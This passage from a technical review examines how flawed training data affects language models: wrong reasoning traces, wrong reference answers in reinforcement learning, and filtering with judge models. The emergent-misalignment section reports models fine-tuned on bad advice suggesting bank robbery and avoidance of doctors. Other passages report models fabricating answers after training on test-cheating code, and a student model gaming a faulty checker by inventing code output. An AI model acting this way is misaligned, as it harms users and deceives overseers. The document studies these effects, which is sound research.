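In every row, incorrect traces were much better than no training, but the 97.7% is near the top of the range. Yuan and colleagues' students always did best when trained only on correct traces, even compared with training on all the traces. The incorrect traces may have done worse partly because there were fewer of them. The 14B writer solves about 80% of problems on a similar test, so it probably produced few incorrect traces. However, the 1.5B writer must have produced many more, and its student lost the most.

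Discarding incorrect traces can also remove the hardest problems from a dataset. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a student trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on one contest and 53.3% on another, while a student trained on only the 421 correct traces scored 43.3% and 33.3%. Filtering removed mostly long traces on difficult problems, but it also removed more than half the data, so the comparison can't show whether the wrong traces were useful in themselves or the student just needed more examples.

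### What the student copies

Yu and colleagues propose that students mainly learn a way of working from such traces, for example how to break a problem into parts and carry a derivation through. They call this the behavioral hypothesis. One of their incorrect traces shows why it is plausible. The problem asks for the product

$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}$$

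The trace gives the general form of the fractions, writes out the product and shows that nearly everything cancels. But it starts counting from 2 instead of 1, so its answer is 503/2 instead of 502. Apart from that slip, it is a good demonstration of how to solve the problem.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from testing the students on their own training problems, where memorizing wrong answers would have lowered their scores. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of these problems before training, 34.6% after training only on wrong answers to them, and 36.4% after training on correct answers.

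In a second test, Yu and colleagues trained two students only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight. There were 444 such problems for one student and 643 for the other, with many traces per problem. The students improved about as much as they did with 3,000 random problems, so they can't have needed new answers. This also makes it less likely that training on incorrect traces helped only because those traces covered harder problems.

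These results are consistent with the mixture formula, under which the student learns to give each response as often as it appears in the data. In fine-tuning, the formula applies to every token, and the final answer takes up only a few of the 1,337 tokens in an average trace from Yu and colleagues. If the mistakes fall in different places in different traces, most examples of any given kind of step are still right. The student therefore learns the right step as the most likely one, even though every trace it saw ended in a wrong answer.

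A right final answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read twenty traces by Gemma-2-27B-IT, ten with right final answers and ten with wrong ones. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, and four of the right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. One of those four double-counted some of the ways to choose four school courses and reached the correct total of 9 by luck. Sorting traces by final answer therefore separates good reasoning from bad only roughly, which helps explain why training on either set often produces similar students.

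The style of a response also matters, sometimes more than its correctness. Du and colleagues asked experienced competition solvers to write detailed solutions to the same 50 problems. Students trained on these solutions scored only 4% to 6%, compared with 21.2% after training on a model's incorrect traces. Chandra and colleagues also found that incorrect model-written traces beat correct human solutions, by 40% to 29% for Gemma-2-2B on grade-school mathematics. But when a model reworded the human solutions to a harder set of problems without changing their content, a 9-billion-parameter student's score rose from 30% to 37%. The style of the human solutions therefore put them at a disadvantage, so these comparisons are weak evidence of how much errors harm training. Comparing correct and incorrect traces by the same writer is a fairer test.

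### Wrong traces that do harm

All the incorrect traces in the table were real attempts to solve valid problems. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a competent model wrote theirs and that many were nearly correct, so their result applies most directly to traces with isolated mistakes.

Chandra and colleagues tested worse traces by asking Gemma-2-27B-IT for completely flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with correct-answer traces and trained Gemma-2-2B on the result. Its accuracy on MATH fell steadily:

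| Share of completely flawed traces | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

Trained only on flawed traces, the student did worse than with no training (12%). These traces looked like ordinary solutions and came from the same model as the good ones, so the layout of a solution isn't enough without some correct steps. The damage may be greater than reported, because Chandra and colleagues give the best score at any point in training, which hides any later decline.

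A weak enough response writer can do similar harm even when nobody makes its answers wrong on purpose. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter writer that solved only 32% of MATH problems generated training data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 60%. Training on all of the small model's traces lowered the student's score to 52%, while training on only those with correct final answers raised it to 69%. Filtering therefore gained 17 points here, but it gained almost nothing for the 32B student with the 14B writer (83.8% against 83.6%). The benefit of discarding wrong traces depends heavily on how good the response writer is.

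A wrong answer in Countdown is less likely to be a useful near miss, because each answer either hits the target or doesn't. That may be why the students trained on correct traces did about twice as well on Countdown as those trained on incorrect ones.

Errors that follow a pattern are also worse than scattered ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used a script to damage correct solutions to grade-school math problems. The script changed one equation, for example by multiplying instead of dividing, and carried the error through to the final answer. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of the data, which differed in the type of error, its position and the share of damaged solutions. The model solved 43.6% of test problems in at least one of two attempts after training on clean data, and 13.8% when every solution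 was damaged.

That is a far bigger loss than Yu and colleagues saw, although in both cases every trace was wrong. This is probably because the script always put its error in the same place, either the first or the last equation. A fully damaged dataset therefore contained no correct example of that step, whereas Qwen3-4B's errors were spread over many steps. The solutions were also only a few lines long, so one bad equation made up much of each trace. Damage to the first equation caused a larger loss than damage to the last.

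Data with a correct trace and a wrong final answer did the most harm. Data with both wrong did less, and data with a wrong trace and the right answer did the least. A student trained on the first kind learns to work out a result and then write down a different one. A chain could produce such pairs by accident if a script attached final answers to the wrong traces.

Reinforcement learning with correct reference answers repaired nearly all of this damage. After it, the models that started from clean traces solved 60.7% of problems in at least one of two attempts, and even the worst damaged version came within two points of that. Starting instead from eight short examples of false addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26, led to 69.3%, while skipping fine-tuning led to 35.0%. Misra and colleagues conclude that the models learned mostly layout from fine-tuning and arithmetic from reinforcement learning.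 Their scoring program accepted only answers in an exact format, which probably made layout matter more than usual. The result covers one small model on one easy set of problems, and the repair doesn't help a developer who stops after fine-tuning.

None of these experiments used flawed problems, such as the ferry question with no departure time or the NuminaMath problem about the jumping rabbit. A student model that copies how responses work through problems would also copy how they hide such flaws. Results about accidental mistakes on solvable problems therefore don't justify keeping these pairs.

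### False facts

A student model can learn less from a false fact than from a failed solution. A solution with one bad step still contains good ones, and the student may be able to do the bad step correctly by itself. But if a response gives the wrong year for a treaty, nothing else in the response points to the right year, and the student can't work it out by reasoning. It can learn the right year only from pretraining or from other pairs about the same treaty.

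True facts can also cause problems if the student hasn't learned them. Suppose the target response correctly names the body that accredits a small college. Training makes that name more probable, although nothing the student has learned supports it. After thousands of such pairs, the student may start to supply a specific name whenever a question calls for one, even when it hasn't learned the answer. The risk is greatest when the response writer is much larger than the student and has learned many facts that the student hasn't. Checking the responses for accuracy would not reveal the problem, because they are all correct.

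Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, varied the share of wrong answers in finance, health, law and programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 pairs in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers were correct. For finance, health and law, they made separate versions with obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. A judge model then rated each fine-tuned model's answers to 100 new questions per subject.

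In the three advice subjects, performance rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct and then levelled off. This is roughly what the mixture formula predicts for scattered errors, since the students gave only their most likely answers. Students trained mostly on subtly wrong answers scored higher than those trained mostly on obviously wrong ones. Subtle errors may do less damage, or the judge may have missed some of them.

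The study by Ouyang and colleagues does not show how much a 10% error rate in the training data lowers performance. They write in the abstract that 10% to 25% incorrect data "dramatically" lowers performance, but in the results section they call the effect insignificant. They also trained no student on entirely correct data. The result they plot for 100% correct data comes from GPT-4o without fine-tuning, which scored 96% to 100%. When a student trained on 90% correct data scores lower than that, the cause could be the wrong answers or the fine-tuning itself. They did not measure how often a student repeated false statements from its training data or invented new ones.

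There is some evidence that training a model on dishonest responses in one area leads it to fabricate in another. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025; not the Wang and colleagues behind Self-Instruct) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming responses that cheated by changing or skipping the tests, or by writing the expected results into the program. Compared with a model trained on honest solutions, it more often made up answers about events after its training data ended. It was also more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have. They also cite earlier work suggesting that training on some true facts can make a model more truthful about unrelated ones. A student may therefore learn from its data how truthful to be in general, as well as the individual facts.

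### Bad advice and insecure code

Responses that are wrong in a way that would hurt the user have the most surprising effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data, and excludes bad answers that only reflect a loss of ability.

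Wang and colleagues showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. It also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They trained a model on each set and tested it on 44 unrelated questions, counting only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

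Training on any of the sets of wrong advice caused misalignment, while training on the sets of correct advice did not. After training on wrong car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, some of it as extreme as telling people never to see a doctor. Subtle errors are also the hardest to catch when filtering data.

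To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better.

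One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on harmful advice would then make the bad characters more active, because they are the kind who would give it. Such characters would also behave badly on other subjects, so the change spreads beyond the training data.

This is close to Yu and colleagues' account of reasoning traces. In both accounts, the student learns the general behaviour that would produce the responses more than their particular content. A careful solver would write honest attempts at a problem, even if they failed, while a malicious or reckless adviser would write deliberately harmful answers. That would explain how wrong answers in mathematics could be useful in one experiment and cause misalignment in the other. However, Yu and colleagues didn't test their students for misalignment.

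### How much bad advice it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect responses while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the responses were subtly wrong for health advice, and 75% for code. In both cases, the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the model still passed every behavioural test. Wang and colleagues warn that 25% is not a safe limit, since other researchers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of malicious data.

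Ouyang and colleagues found a much higher threshold. They saw noticeable misalignment in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and none from mixed programming data. Part of the difference probably comes from the test, because they always took the model's most likely answer, while Wang and colleagues drew random samples. A harmful answer with a probability of 20% might therefore never appear in Ouyang and colleagues' results. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* argues that a reported rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup, so neither threshold will carry over directly to another project.

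The share of bad examples also doesn't measure how harmful each one is. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes estimates of how much each training example contributes to misalignment, and argues that sorting data into benign and malign is too simple. Different models broadly agreed on which examples were harmful, but the most influential ones varied with the model's family and size. A list of the worst examples for one student model would therefore only partly apply to another.

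### How accidental errors differ

The data in these experiments differs from the output of an ordinary chain. GPT-4o was told to be wrong, so its errors all tend towards advice that would harm the person asking. A chain's errors are accidental, mostly miscounted totals, missing inputs and invented details with no common purpose, and most of the responses around them are good. In most recent audits, 2% to 18% of items were faulty. That is below the share that caused visible misalignment in health advice, but it can exceed the 5% at which the internal feature began to change.

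Wang and colleagues came closest to testing accidental errors when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on mistakes made by people. They used about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions, 6,000 insecure functions from real software, and 1,876 general questions that were broken or violated content rules. The broken ones included mismatches, such as an answer that refers to a graph the model can't see.

Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but this was probably a different effect from emergent misalignment. The misaligned answers came with incoherent, rambling text, and good human data caused almost as much misalignment as bad human data. Among models that stayed coherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. Misalignment and incoherence both fell when GPT-4o lightly reworded the human responses, which suggests that the unfamiliar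 style partly caused them. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that human errors could cause emergent misalignment, especially if the errors are more clearly malicious. They also didn't test a model's honest mistakes, although the human results make it seem unlikely that occasional mistakes of this kind would make a student model malicious.

If misalignment does occur, it seems easy to reverse. Fewer than 150 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, and the same amount of correct health advice worked almost as well. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, so correct data on the original subject is the better remedy.

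A chain could still produce the dangerous kind of data by accident, because many developers have models write bad responses on purpose, to train error detectors or to serve as the worse half of a preference pair. If a script copied those responses into the target field, the student would train on thousands of deliberately wrong answers, much like those in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Developers can guard against this by storing such responses separately, labelling each one as deliberately wrong, and searching the final training file for the label.

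## Reinforcement learning with wrong reference answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses less of a chain's output than supervised fine-tuning does. The developer discards the reasoning trace and keeps only the question and the response writer's final answer, which becomes the reference answer. In this setting, a mismatched pair is a question with a wrong reference answer. The student never sees that answer, so it affects training only through the rewards.

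### One group of eight answers

Most developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The student answers each question several times, and each answer gets an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than its group. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give the formula as

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

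Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and the reward $r_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the student answers the ferry question eight times. Four answers are 10:26, which is correct, two are 10:16, one is 10:36, and one is 9:86. With the correct reference, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. If the response writer made a mistake and the reference is 10:16, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The table also includes a reference of 3:15, which the student never gives.

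| Student's answer | Times given | Advantage if the reference is 10:26 | If it is 10:16 | If it is 3:15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:26 | 4 | +1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 10:16 | 2 | −1 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 10:36 or 9:86 | 2 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 |

With 10:16 as the reference, training makes the four correct responses less likely by the same amount as the absurd 9:86. The formula also gives a matching answer a larger advantage when fewer answers match. If only one of the eight answers had been 10:16, its advantage would have been 2.65.

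With 3:15 as the reference, every answer gets the same reward and the student learns nothing from the question. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference active if the student can produce it and inactive if it can't. Training on an inactive reference wastes computing time, while training on an active one teaches the student the wrong answer.

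The error rate of the references is different from the error rate of the rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment that used the student's own majority answers as references. At the start, only 37% of the references were right, but 92% of the rewards were right because the student's wrong answers rarely matched a wrong reference.

### Why this differs from copying a trace

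In supervised fine-tuning, the student copies a whole trace, and even an incorrect trace usually contains many correct steps. In reinforcement learning, a wrong reference answer provides no steps to copy, so training rewards the student's own traces that contain a mistake leading to that answer and makes its correct traces less likely. Fine-tuning on a wrong response lowers the probability of the right one only indirectly, by raising the probability of the wrong one.

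The most harmful errors also differ between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning changes the student most when the student gives the target response a low probability. In reinforcement learning, a wrong reference has no effect if the student would never produce that answer, and a large effect if it matches a mistake the student often makes. Wrong references are therefore most harmful when they come from the student itself or from a model that makes the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that such shared mistakes are common, even between models from different companies.

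### The case for tolerance

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math questions for 300 steps with several kinds of reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
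| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

For the wrong answers, Shao and colleagues took questions where the model's most common answer disagreed with the known one, and used that common answer as the reference. These are active references, and training on them still gave most of the gain. The researchers suggest two reasons. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the student's reasoning was largely correct. The student also had to finish its solution and state a clear answer to receive any reward, so training partly taught it to do both.

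In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) inverted 40% of the rewards in mathematics training. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% with correct rewards. Rewarding only stock phrases such as "first, I need to" took the same model above 70% at its peak. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on correct answers.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why inverted rewards do so little harm. Inverting every reward in a group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

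$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At $p=0.4$ the student still moves in the right direction on average, but only a fifth as strongly. In the paper's programming experiments, Qwen3 8B stayed within about two percentage points of its score with correct rewards when the rewards were inverted in up to 30% of groups, and did much worse at 40% and above. Inverting individual rewards did more damage than inverting whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the model's best score fell from 0.900 to about 0.86 when individual rewards were inverted and to about 0.89 when whole groups were.

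In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues extend the rule to checkers that make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. They start with 1, then subtract the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and the share of right answers that don't. In theory, a student learns more slowly as this number falls, learns nothing at zero, and gets worse below zero. In their programming tests, rewarding wrong answers harmed learning more than rejecting right ones, even when the number was the same.

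A wrong reference usually has a different effect from an inverted reward. Inverting the rewards on the ferry question would favour 10:16, 10:36 and 9:86 equally, while a wrong reference favours a single mistake. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a question came up, whereas a stored reference stays wrong throughout training. Zhu and Kang object similarly to Lv and colleagues' experiment, because most real checkers are fixed rules that give the same verdict every time.

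### Re-checking the "incorrect" answers

Zhu and Kang started with the references labeled wrong in Shao and colleagues' experiment. They read 20 at random and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the original dataset stored only one. Other answers were right but written in a form that the checking program didn't recognize.

To clean the data, the researchers asked GPT-5 Pro for every correct answer to each question. A program and then a second model, GPT-5, compared the supposedly wrong reference with that list. The researchers read 100 of the verdicts, revised GPT-5's prompt to prevent the errors they found, and repeated the process until a fresh sample of 100 had no errors. They removed the 16.4% of references that were judged correct, which left 12,769 questions.

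Some correct references may have remained. If only 16.4% had been correct at the start, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more correct ones about one time in a hundred. The judge probably didn't make many errors, given the final check of 100 verdicts, but GPT-5 Pro could have left valid answers off its lists.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO in groups of 16. The student with only wrong references scored 9.0 percentage points lower than the one with correct references on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. The AIME and AMC tests included contests held after the model's release, so it can't have memorized the answers to those. A student rewarded only for putting an answer in a box did as well as the one with wrong references, or slightly better.

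The average loss across the benchmarks grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang found no safe level. But for a developer whose chain gets one reference in ten wrong, 1.5 points is the more relevant figure, and a second training run could change scores by about that much by chance.

"Destructive" is a strong word for these results, because on single attempts the student with wrong references still did better than before training. Cleaning the data also explains only part of the disagreement with Shao and colleagues, whose student with wrong references finished 5 points behind the one with correct references on MATH-500, compared with 9 points for Zhu and Kang. If the score falls evenly as the share of wrong references rises from 10% to 100%, replacing the 16.4% of references that were correct with wrong ones should lower it by about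 1.5 points. If 40% had been correct, as in the sample of 20, the drop would be about 3.7 points. Longer training probably matters too. Zhu and Kang's student with wrong references did best at around step 200 and then declined, while the one with correct references improved until about step 600. A comparison at 300 steps, like Shao and colleagues', would therefore show a smaller gap.

References unrelated to the question did far more harm. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the student finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level, even though they stopped training early, possibly because the student rarely matched such numbers and a lone match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9. A script that attaches references to the wrong questions could have the same effect.

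### Algorithms that should correct for noise

Zhu and Kang also tried five modified versions of GRPO with half of the reference answers wrong. Some limit how far one update can change the student, some skip groups in which every answer got the same reward, and one, called PGFC, adjusts the rewards for a known error rate. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct references.

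PGFC failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate. It assumes that errors are random, so it can correct their average effect. If the reference for one question is always 10:16, the fact that half of all references are wrong doesn't help the algorithm with that question.

### Correcting 372 database queries

The experiments so far used artificial errors. To study real errors, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a human-written text-to-SQL dataset that pairs each question with a database query meant to answer it. The student writes its own query and earns a reward if that query returns the same result as the stored one.

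For 600 training records, one author proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third settled disagreements. They changed 372 records, or 62%. That is well above the 34% that *SALUS* reports for its sample of BIRD, so the two teams may have applied different standards or read different parts of the dataset.

Zhu and Kang trained five models, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, once on the original records and once on the corrected ones. They tested the models on a separate part of BIRD that another group had corrected. Training on the corrected records gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the original ones, and using PGFC on the original records did not reliably close the gap.

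This is the strongest evidence in the study for a developer with a limited budget. The errors were natural, the students were large and came from several families, and correcting only a few hundred records made a clear difference. The effect per record might be smaller in a dataset of a million questions, where the student trains on each one fewer times and the correct records can offset some of the damage.

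### Why a coin toss can help

Zhu and Kang's results don't explain why random rewards helped, since random rewards don't use reference answers. In the original experiments, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, though it couldn't run the code. After training, it wrote code in over 90%. It was right much more often when it wrote code.

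They attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. They calculate that the limit favours whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards carry no information. In their revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues add that such gains don't reflect a real improvement in ability. They also leave out the result for wrong references, although the revision predates Zhu and Kang's paper.

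Others doubt this explanation or the size of the gain:

- *Memorized test problems.* Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and found little or no benefit for Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that such rewards make Qwen2.5 recall memorized answers.
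- *Starting scores that were too low.* Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that better prompts raise the untrained models' scores, so part of the reported gain comes from a poor baseline.
- *A clipping effect that is too weak.* According to Gupta and Joshi, a third group of researchers calculated that clipping is too small an influence to account for the gains, and saw gains outside the Qwen family as well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipping under random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's answers are.

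In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the memorization theory with newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two versions of OLMo-2 7B, saved at different points in its pretraining, on identical responses with identical random rewards. In one set of 16 runs, the later version gained an average of 4.5 points from a start of 13.5%, though its best run reached 80.0%. The earlier version gained 0.6 points on average. Memorized answers can't explain a gain on new problems, and the difference between the two versions must come from what each had already learned.

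The cause is still disputed, but if random rewards can raise a student's score by 20 points, a rising score doesn't prove that the reference answers are good. A developer can check by training a second copy of the student with random rewards and comparing the two scores.

### Tests on other models

Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a model with imperfect rewards, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. The few results from other model families suggest that tolerance of wrong rewards varies between families. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards inverted, a level that Qwen2.5-7B handled easily.

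Yang and colleagues came closest to testing Zhu and Kang's result independently. They trained three student models on 800 mathematics questions, half of which had wrong references. The inactive wrong references were strings that a student would almost never write. For the active ones, they waited for the student to give a wrong answer and then used that answer as the reference. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

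| Student | Before training | Half inactive | Half active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.8 | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 29.5 | 46.8 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34.8 | 44.2 | 38.1 |

All three students improved, and active references did more harm than inactive ones, though only slightly more for the smallest student. The gap for that student was larger at other error rates. With 10% of the references wrong, it scored 44.5 when they were inactive and 38.2 when they were active. With 90% wrong, it scored 36.2 when they were inactive and 21.7, below its starting score, when they were active. These active references changed along with the student's mistakes, so a fixed file of references would probably do less harm.

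Early in training, the students also became more accurate on questions with wrong references, because skills they learned from questions with correct references carried over. Yang and colleagues use this improvement to correct references during training. When the student's most common answer to a question stays the same and becomes more frequent, it replaces the stored reference. With half of the references wrong and active, this raised the smallest student's average from 35.5 to 41.9. The gain depended heavily on how fast the answer's frequency had to rise before it could replace the reference. Halving that threshold removed the gain, and raising it by half left a gain of only 1.3 points. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the new answer must also outperform the stored reference by a set margin.

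### Mistakes that one answer can exploit

The worst errors let a student earn rewards on many questions with the same trick. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums with decimals and built specific errors into the checker. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly just slowed training.

A checker that accepted any response containing the word "Certainly" made learning stall early, because the student could earn full rewards without improving its arithmetic. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The student had learned to write code that it couldn't run and to invent the output. Few responses contained the word at first, so measuring the checker's error rate before training would not have revealed the problem.

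These faults were in the checker, but a chain can introduce a similar fault in its references. If a script stores "0" or "None" whenever it fails to find the final answer in a response, thousands of questions may share that reference. A student will then be rewarded each time it answers "0" to a question whose reference is "0" by mistake. Counting the most frequent references before training is an easy way to find this fault.

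### Warning signs during training

Zhu and Kang compared training with wrong and correct references and found several differences that a developer could watch for:

- The student's responses were 5.2% to 23.9% shorter. On AIME problems they averaged 932 tokens with only wrong references and 1,343 with correct ones, and even 10% wrong references cut the average by 76 tokens.
- The average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong references, although accuracy was lower.
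- The entropy of the student's outputs was 9% lower on average.
- Accuracy peaked early and then fell.
- Given several attempts at each problem, the student solved fewer problems than before training, by up to 6.1 points.

The high reward is a sign of only one kind of error. The model already tended to give these reference answers, so it could match them easily. If it couldn't match the references, the reward would be unusually low. Shorter responses and lower entropy can also have harmless causes, and Gupta and Joshi advise against using entropy to judge whether training is healthy.

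These results are a reason to track a trustworthy measure of correctness alongside the training reward, as Egashira and colleagues did. When one model writes the questions and another writes the reference answers, this means setting aside a few hundred questions of the same kind, having people check the answers, and testing the student on them throughout training. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy on those questions stays flat or falls, the reference answers or the checker need inspection before training continues.

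## Filtering pairs with judge models, reward models and training loss

People can read a few hundred pairs, but a dataset may contain millions, so developers have a program score every pair and drop those that score badly. Scoring takes the least compute when the program only reads the pair and doesn't work out the answer again.

### Where the scores come from

A judge model receives a prompt with the pair and a rubric, and returns a verdict or a score, usually with reasons. Developers can change what it checks by editing the prompt, and the reasons help them see why it rejected a pair. The price depends heavily on the model. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judge models compare pairs of conversations. The open model Gemma 4 31B cost $0.0023 per comparison, or about $2,300 per million. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge, cost more than ten times as much.

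A reward model gives each response a single number $R$. Developers usually train it on examples in which someone preferred one response, $a$, to another response to the same instruction, $b$:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(b)-R(a)\big)}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters here, so adding 5 to every score for one instruction would change nothing. A score of 2 can therefore be good for one instruction and poor for another. This makes filtering harder, because a filter compares pairs with different instructions, and the developer has to choose a cutoff by testing it on labelled pairs. Tang and colleagues point out that a single number also can't show where an error is or what kind it is. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, can at least show where the error is.

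The student can also supply a score, because fine-tuning already computes the probability of every token in the target response. If the student keeps finding a response unlikely, the response may not belong with its instruction. Weber-Genzel and colleagues average the probabilities over the $T$ tokens of the response and the $K$ epochs (passes through the data):

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{k,t}$$

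Here $p_{k,t}$ is the probability that the student gives token $t$ in epoch $k$, and a low average marks a pair as suspect. The training loss uses the logarithms of the same probabilities, so it can rank pairs differently. Suppose one response has three tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.01, and another has four tokens at 0.5. The first has the higher average (0.68 against 0.5) but also the higher loss (4.9 against 2.8), because the logarithm makes a single very unlikely token add a lot to the loss.

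### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

With $e$ for the error rate before filtering, and $s_e$ and $s_p$ again for the shares of bad pairs caught and good pairs passed, the error rate among the pairs the filter keeps is

$$e' = \frac{e\,(1-s_e)}{e\,(1-s_e) + (1-e)\,s_p}$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 pairs are bad, and a judge model correctly classifies 75% of the good pairs and 75% of the bad ones. It keeps 525 good pairs and 75 bad ones, so 12.5% of the pairs it keeps are still bad. It also throws away 175 of the 700 good pairs.

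The filter multiplies the ratio of bad to good pairs by $(1-s_e)/s_p$, which is one third in this example. If a second judge of the same quality made its mistakes independently of the first, keeping only the pairs that both pass would cut the share of bad pairs from the original 30% to 4.5%, but would also lose 44% of the good pairs. A second judge that always agreed with the first would change nothing. Models share many of their errors, so the real gain lies somewhere in between.

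When the multiplier is above 1, filtering makes the data worse. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found this in R-Zero, the self-training loop that keeps questions on which the model's answers partly disagree. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to check a sample of 200 questions from each round. By the fifth round, 60.5% of the questions were invalid before the filter and 72.4% after it. An invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one.

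### How well judges spotted flawed mathematics

*MathDebugger* makes it possible to put real numbers into the formula. Its makers took seed questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from the harder MATH, and had GPT-4o and two open models write new ones. Ten of the prompts asked for a specific flaw. The makers grouped the flaws into four types, with 500 questions each:

- missing conditions, such as a request for a rectangle's area that gives only the ratio of its sides
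- contradictions, such as a rectangle of 10 by 5 metres with a perimeter of 50 metres
- unrealistic conditions, such as train carriages that hold 32.5 passengers each
- faulty expression, such as a square with a radius

Thirty graduate students solved the questions before labelling them, and ten reviewers checked the labels, at a cost of about $50,000. For the answers, three models of different sizes attempted 2,000 sound questions and got 610 wrong, so the mistakes in the answers are natural, unlike the flaws in the questions, which are deliberate.

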